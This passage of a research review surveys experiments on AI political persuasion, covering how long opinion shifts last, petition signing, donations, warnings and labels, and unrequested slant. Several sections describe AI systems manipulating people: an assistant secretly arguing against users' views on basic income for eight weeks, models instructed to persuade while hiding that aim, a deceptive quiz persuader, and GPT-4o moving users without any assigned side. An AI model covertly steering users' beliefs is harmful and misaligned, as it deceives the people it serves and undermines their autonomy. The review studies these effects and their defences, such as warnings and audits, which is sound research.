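In two separate studies, about 40% of the effect on policy opinions remained after roughly a month. Among people in the UK who talked to GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect remained for the first set of conversations, on ten chosen issues, and 42% for the second, on hundreds of issues.

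The changes in opinion probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% each month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point in ten months. In the expert study, a shift of 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) remained after a median of ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so a proper test would need several follow-ups with the same people.

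The expert study's results are consistent with AI and human persuasion fading at the same rate. The human effect was no longer detectable months later, but it was smaller to begin with, so this doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, about 1 point would have remained, well inside the interval of −1.1 to 1.9. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans months later (interval 0.5 to 2.4), which also fits equal rates of fading.

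The researchers had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster. AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back. The researchers found no sign of faster fading, though their estimates are too uncertain to rule it out.

### Who came back

Of the roughly 4,000 people in the expert study's three opinion experiments, 2,782 answered the follow-up in September 2026. People who return to a survey may be more attentive than those who don't, so the result may not hold for everyone. The result would be more misleading if the AI conversations had affected who returned, but return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and AI's lead held when the researchers adjusted for dropouts.

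The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments. This left them less freedom to choose an analysis because it gave a favorable result.

The result of the American election study is harder to interpret. Vargiu and Nai write that about a third of the effect persisted, which they take as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the effects as weaker but still evident a month later.

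The third comes from a regression in which Lin and colleagues used each participant's change in rating during the conversation to predict their change between the first rating and the follow-up. The coefficient was 0.34, where 1 would mean that the whole change had lasted and 0 that none of it had.

This method can give a positive answer even if the AI persuaded nobody. Suppose someone whose real preference is 60 carelessly enters 54 before the conversation, then 60 after it and 60 again a month later. They seem to have made a lasting six-point change, though their opinion never moved. If nobody's real opinion changed and every rating contained a small random error, the coefficient would be close to 0.5. Lin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, but they assumed that all movement during the conversation came from the AI.

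Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. The remaining gap was 26% of the original and was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues point out that such a comparison can easily miss a small effect that has shrunk further, especially since 16% of participants didn't return.

The data on intended votes don't settle whether the American effect lasted. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI, almost the same gap as immediately after the conversation. But the effect on intentions to vote for Trump had fallen to zero. It would be odd for persuasion to last completely for one candidate and vanish for the other, so chance is a likely explanation for the difference. Some of the American effect may well have lasted, but the evidence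 is much weaker than for the British policies.

### Whether participants were only being polite

Even a small lasting effect helps answer a common objection to survey experiments, that participants change their ratings to please the researchers. For this to explain the 1.9 points in the expert study, people would have had to remember which side a stranger had argued five to ten months earlier, and still want to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This is hard to believe, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues.

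*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) makes a similar argument about changes in moral views that lasted at least two weeks. Its evidence is weaker because each group had only about 60 people, and many could probably remember their earlier answers.

The argument applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. The other 11 points may have been real persuasion that wore off, or some may have come from participants giving polite answers, and a follow-up can't show which.

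### Fading and opinion control

If opinions drift back, anyone who wants to control them has to keep persuading the same people, despite opposing influence from friends, news and opponents. In the earlier referendum example, a 16-point shift raised support for an unpopular policy from 31% to 62%. If only 14% of that shift remained, support would be about 35%, and the policy would lose badly.

But the effect of a conversation in the final week before an election has little time to fade. Even the 1.9 points that remained in the expert study are more than the roughly 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues found immediately after a campaign advertisement, although opinions of British policies are probably easier to change than opinions of presidential candidates.

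Repeated conversations could matter much more than a single one. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves people 10 points, and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many months, the effect just after each conversation would approach:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

It would then fall to about 7 points before the next conversation. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful if AI persuades mainly by telling people things they didn't know. The expert study leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

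### Signing a petition

A petition signature or a charity donation stands even if the change of opinion behind it later fades. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues report two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person talked with an AI about one of eight causes, such as proportional representation or the treatment of mother pigs, or had a neutral conversation. They could then sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

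The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence. People could earn more for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the AI added only 2.3 clicks. That result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition on child poverty.

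The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not tend to gain the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

These correlations are too imprecise to show that opinions and actions are unrelated. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. All eight strategies in the second experiment also raised the signing rate by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to correlate with opinions.

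The results for different instructions are better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions, but both gained about the same number of signatures. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act worked better, as did leading them through a series of small commitments. An AI that could combine all the strategies was the most effective.

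The groups whose opinions changed most also reported learning more from the conversation, but the groups with the largest increase in signatures did not. So how far a model or prompt changes opinions may be a poor guide to how well it gets people to act.

A likely reason is that the AI affected opinions and actions in different people. In an exploratory analysis, it changed opinions mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who has wanted proportional representation for years doesn't need more facts about it, but may need a push to sign. Entrenched opinions therefore offer less protection than they seem to, because a campaign that can't win over its opponents may still gain from an AI that gets its own supporters to act.

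### Giving money

The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with professional fundraisers. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, tried by text to persuade participants to donate to the charity. Other participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves. A control group discussed something unrelated. All participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

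| Persuader | Increase in the share of the bonus donated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 percentage points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 percentage points | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The bonus was £1, so the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

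The AI raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers, but moved opinions less than twice as far. The number of factual claims may not explain this difference, since facts about an issue did little to increase signatures in the petition experiments. The researchers didn't repeat the donation experiment with an AI that typed at human speed, so nobody knows whether its advantage would have disappeared, as it did for opinions.

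About four and a half months later, returning participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 percentage points (interval −2.2 to 5.0). The original donations were real, but the conversations don't seem to have had a lasting effect on people's generosity to the charity.

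Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than giving away money people already have. The experiment shows that AI can affect a real financial decision, but the canvassers again had to type instead of talk face to face.

### Intended votes

Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more likely people were to choose a candidate after talking to an AI that argued for that candidate than after talking to one that argued for the rival.

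| Election | Candidate | Difference in intended vote, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

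These differences are large enough to decide many elections, if people voted as they said they would and enough of them had such conversations. Each difference again combines the effects of two opposing AIs.

The American AIs also made their own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote. The increase was about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale compared with supporters who talked to the rival's AI, and 4 to 5 points among people who weren't already completely certain to vote. This fits the petition experiments, in which the AI mainly got existing supporters to act. In Canada, however, neither AI significantly raised its candidate's supporters' likelihood of voting, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

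Argyle and colleagues likewise found that AI messages arguing for a position on a policy shifted stated support towards candidates who shared that position.

None of these experiments measured real votes. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check how a participant voted. They could, however, use American turnout records to see who voted, or offer the AI in randomly chosen districts and compare the official results. Until someone does this, the petition experiments are the closest evidence of political action, but signing a petition is much easier than voting. Participants could sign a minute after the AI had made its case, whereas voters may have weeks to hear from the other side.

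## What could weaken or strengthen AI persuasion

A voter who has weeks to hear from the other side may also learn that somebody instructed the chatbot to change their mind. Telling people this in advance can cut the effect of a conversation by as much as half, so current AI persuasion is not unstoppable. But most experiments test one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. An AI that somebody talks to every day might be more persuasive than the chatbots in those studies.

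### Warnings and labels

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with an AI. Before the conversation, some participants read that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or same-sex marriage, with 1,216 people. The AI argued against each person's view, or took a random side if their view was near the middle of the scale.

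The warning reduced opinion change by 48% on average (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

The 48% may overstate how much the warning protects people in many conversations. The warning removed about 2.1 points from an average change of 8.4, or a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 48% probably depends more on the first experiment, which had much larger groups for each comparison. The reduction is real, but "between a quarter and a half" is a safer summary than "half".

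A label that only identifies the AI seems to have no effect on how persuasive it is. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of 60 policies, and participants believed that a campaign promoting the policy had contacted them.

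| What participants saw | Average movement towards the AI's side |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar finding by Gallegos and colleagues (2026) that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

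Labels can fail while warnings work because they give people different information. The label added nothing new in the British experiment, where at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. That can't fully explain why labels fail on written messages, where the author is often less obvious. But a reader who knows that a machine wrote an argument has no particular reason to think it is one-sided, unless they also know that somebody told the machine to win the argument.

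Warnings may be less effective when the dispute is about facts, because people can judge an explanation of the evidence without trusting whoever offers it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points among people who had the standard conversation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The warned group had 132 people, so the study could have missed a moderate protective effect. Costello and colleagues still estimate a probability of at least 97% that the AI kept half or more of its effect.

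The researchers in the British experiment published the chatbot's instructions, which a dishonest campaign wouldn't do. Honest campaigns also have some reason not to, because participants who saw the instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is easier to use, since a school or public broadcaster could give it without the campaign's cooperation. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and it may have much less effect on people who heard it months earlier.

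Even with full disclosure, the British participants moved 6.3 points, about five times the effect Coppock and colleagues found for a campaign advertisement. The comparison favors AI because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive.

### Counter-arguments and rules

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of hearing both sides. In its experiment, 83 people talked to a chatbot that opposed their opinion, supported it or gave a balanced view. The opposing chatbot changed the opinions of 59% of its users, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the supportive one. Giving a balanced view therefore seems to have removed most of the opposing chatbot's extra persuasive effect. But with fewer than 30 people per group, the true gap between the opposing and balanced chatbots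 could be anywhere from about 3 to 50 percentage points.

A balanced chatbot also differs from two rival chatbots that each argue for their own side. In a real campaign, a voter might talk to the rivals weeks apart, or to only one of them. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments talked to only one side's AI, so the results can't show how much a second conversation, with the other side's AI, would reverse the effect of the first.

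Regulation could help people recognise a one-sided argument. EU law requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main logic of that targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that this law doesn't cover chatbots, but suggest it is a better model for regulation than AI labels.

OpenAI limits political campaigning with its products, but that rule applies to customers and doesn't necessarily make the model refuse. When instructed to persuade people and hide that aim, GPT-5.6 Terra moved opinions by more than 12 points. Velez and colleagues likewise got DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to argue covertly against users' views. A company might reasonably treat these research projects differently from a campaign, but they suggest that it can't rely on its model to enforce the rule.

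Velez and colleagues think outsiders could catch a company that secretly changes its chatbot's politics. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the answers, so auditors who ask the same questions repeatedly could notice when the answers change. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT shows that a small team can do something similar with ordinary users' accounts.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

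Velez and colleagues also provide the best evidence on prolonged use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other familiar features, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. On the yes-or-no question about $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point and not statistically significant. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no sign that the effect was growing.

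Most people received very little persuasion over the eight weeks. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for persuasion. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to the covert persuader never encountered basic income. When the assistant did raise it, the sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

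Velez and colleagues found no larger effect among people who received more persuasion. They used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would give the assistant, then compared the third with the most predicted openings to the third with the fewest. The first group averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the second averaged 0.78. Both averages are so low that the result is little guide to what twenty full arguments would do.

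A company could tell its assistant to argue more forcefully, but people might notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly less willing to keep using the assistant and slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. People didn't use the covert persuader any less, but the researchers were paying them to.

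In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept to one model and one topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each ten-turn conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they remained of their original arguments.

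Carrillo and colleagues present their data for others to analyse, who could check whether people report less change by the fourth week. The paper itself reports no such trend. It describes no control group, so a trend wouldn't show what the AI had caused. The AI was told to point out fallacies whatever the participant believed, rather than win people over to a fixed position. The final data cover fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered, probably those most willing to keep talking to an AI.

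### Trust, memory and companionship

Regular use seems to make people trust an AI more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had neither. Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful.

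Giving the chatbot a memory didn't increase that closeness or make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had a memory did accept plausible suggestions more often. The rate at which they shared personal information also grew faster, and a persuader could later use that information. But the study didn't involve politics, and personal information added little to political persuasion in the UK experiments.

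By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. This fits Harari's fear that people will come to rely on one artificial adviser. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how their attitudes would have developed without one.

Greater trust probably makes AI somewhat more persuasive. Across three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 2.1 points more belief change. In the basic income study, a month of ordinary use raised trust in the assistant by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.23 on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two gives only about half a point more belief change. This estimate is crude because the studies measured different kinds of trust, and people who trust AI may differ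 in other ways. Years with an AI companion could build far more trust than a month with an assistant.

A better test would randomly vary how companionable the AI is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a suitable method, in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomised whether the model had a memory and whether it discussed emotional or political topics. Adding a control group and instructing the model to persuade could show whether people are more easily persuaded by an AI they like.

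### Voice, flattery and training

Speech might make an AI more persuasive by making it seem more human, but it also limits how much information the AI can give. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views.

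| GPT-4o's instructions | Average shift, converted to a 0-to-100 scale |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" |
| No assigned side | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" |

All three shifts were statistically significant, although GPT-4o had no instruction to persuade. The experiment shows that AI can change opinions through speech, but not that speech works better than text, because nobody had the same conversation in writing. The speed-limit test in the expert study suggests that an AI loses some of its advantage when it has to deliver fewer words, so voice would have to add enough rapport to make up for that loss.

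Flattery doesn't seem to help AI change people's opinions. Frantzi and colleagues classified most of the conversations as sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o praised the user or avoided challenging them. Sycophancy wasn't associated with opinion change, although people who encountered more of it considered the AI more persuasive. The researchers didn't randomly vary sycophancy, so this is weak evidence about its effects.

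The finding still matters for training. Deller's argument assumes that people can tell when something has persuaded them, but people in this study rated the three versions of GPT-4o as similarly persuasive even though the versions changed their opinions by different amounts. A developer who trained an AI on such ratings might make it more flattering rather than more persuasive. Training on measured changes in belief avoids that problem, and the UK reward model shows that this can work. Velez and colleagues changed only their assistant's instructions, so an assistant trained to persuade covertly might do better than theirs.

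### Slant that nobody requested

The most worrying result in the voice experiment may be that GPT-4o moved people towards one side when it was given no side to defend (last row of the table). Potter and colleagues had already raised this possibility in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), a study of language models' political leanings and their influence on voters.

GPT-4o also argued better for the side it seemed to favor. It addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed when it had to defend "not far enough", but only 25% when it had to defend "too far", where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that a model's built-in leanings could give some political positions an advantage regardless of their merit. They acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may instead be harder to find. Some participants may also have hesitated to give an unfashionable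 answer. The study can't separate these possibilities because it covered only one topic and one model, which has since been retired.

Deliberately biased chatbots can sway people quickly. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) describes research in which openly biased chatbots often influenced people by reframing the subject. A company could add such a bias, but a clumsy attempt is easy to spot. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

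A subtler slant would mostly affect people who bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Those shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large, so the same slant repeated across all of them could matter more than a campaign's chatbot if different companies' models lean the same way.

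### Many accounts at once

Burtell and Woodside imagined thousands of fake accounts, which might make an opinion look popular in a way that one chatbot can't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. But in the main experiments, each participant talks to one persuader in private, so multiplying their results by the number of accounts wouldn't predict what a coordinated network would achieve.

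Evidence about social support is limited and indirect. Costello and colleagues asked people how many of their friends and relatives shared their conspiracy belief, and found that the number made no significant difference to how much the AI weakened it. Among the quarter of people with the most support, the AI still reduced belief by 7.3 points. If support from real friends offers so little protection, pretended support from strangers might add less than people fear. But the friends' support existed before the conversation, whereas a hostile network could answer each doubt as it arose.

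### Whether psychology sets a limit

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that human psychology may limit how far an AI can persuade anyone. A counterargument is that today's experiments mostly test ordinary models given a written instruction and a few minutes to talk, so they are weak evidence of what a model fully optimised for persuasion could do.

A single conversation can't settle this. Suppose that one person can move at most 20 points and that each conversation covers 30% of the distance left. Another person has no such limit and moves 6 points every time. Ignoring any fading between conversations, their total movement would be:

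| Conversations | With a 20-point limit | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 60 points |

If the psychological argument is right, repeated conversations should soon have little further effect, and different ways of improving an AI should all reach the same limit on persuasion. If weak optimisation is the problem instead, better training and longer contact should keep producing gains, including on opinions that barely move today.

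Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion may weaken as an interaction continues. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that people became less likely to change their stance as a conversation went on, and that most had settled by about the twenty-first turn. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a quiz study by Schoenegger and colleagues, found that DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points ahead of human persuaders but lost about 0.8 points with each further question, while the humans showed no significant decline. People who recognised that an AI was arguing for a wrong answer complied much less afterwards, so part of the decline may come from learning to distrust a deceptive persuader. An honest AI might not lose influence in this way.

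In the expert study, the AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any of the 275 human persuaders. The best human moved people 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. Someone who had studied only the humans might have concluded that one conversation can't move people much more than 10 points, mistaking the persuaders' limit for the audience's.

Today's AI results could mislead in the same way. The reward model produced only small gains with commercial models. People may have been close to the limit of how far they could be persuaded, or the candidate replies may just have been too similar. None of these experiments shows the limit for a single conversation. They provide even less evidence about months of contact, because nobody has yet compared one full persuasive conversation with ten on the same political issue.
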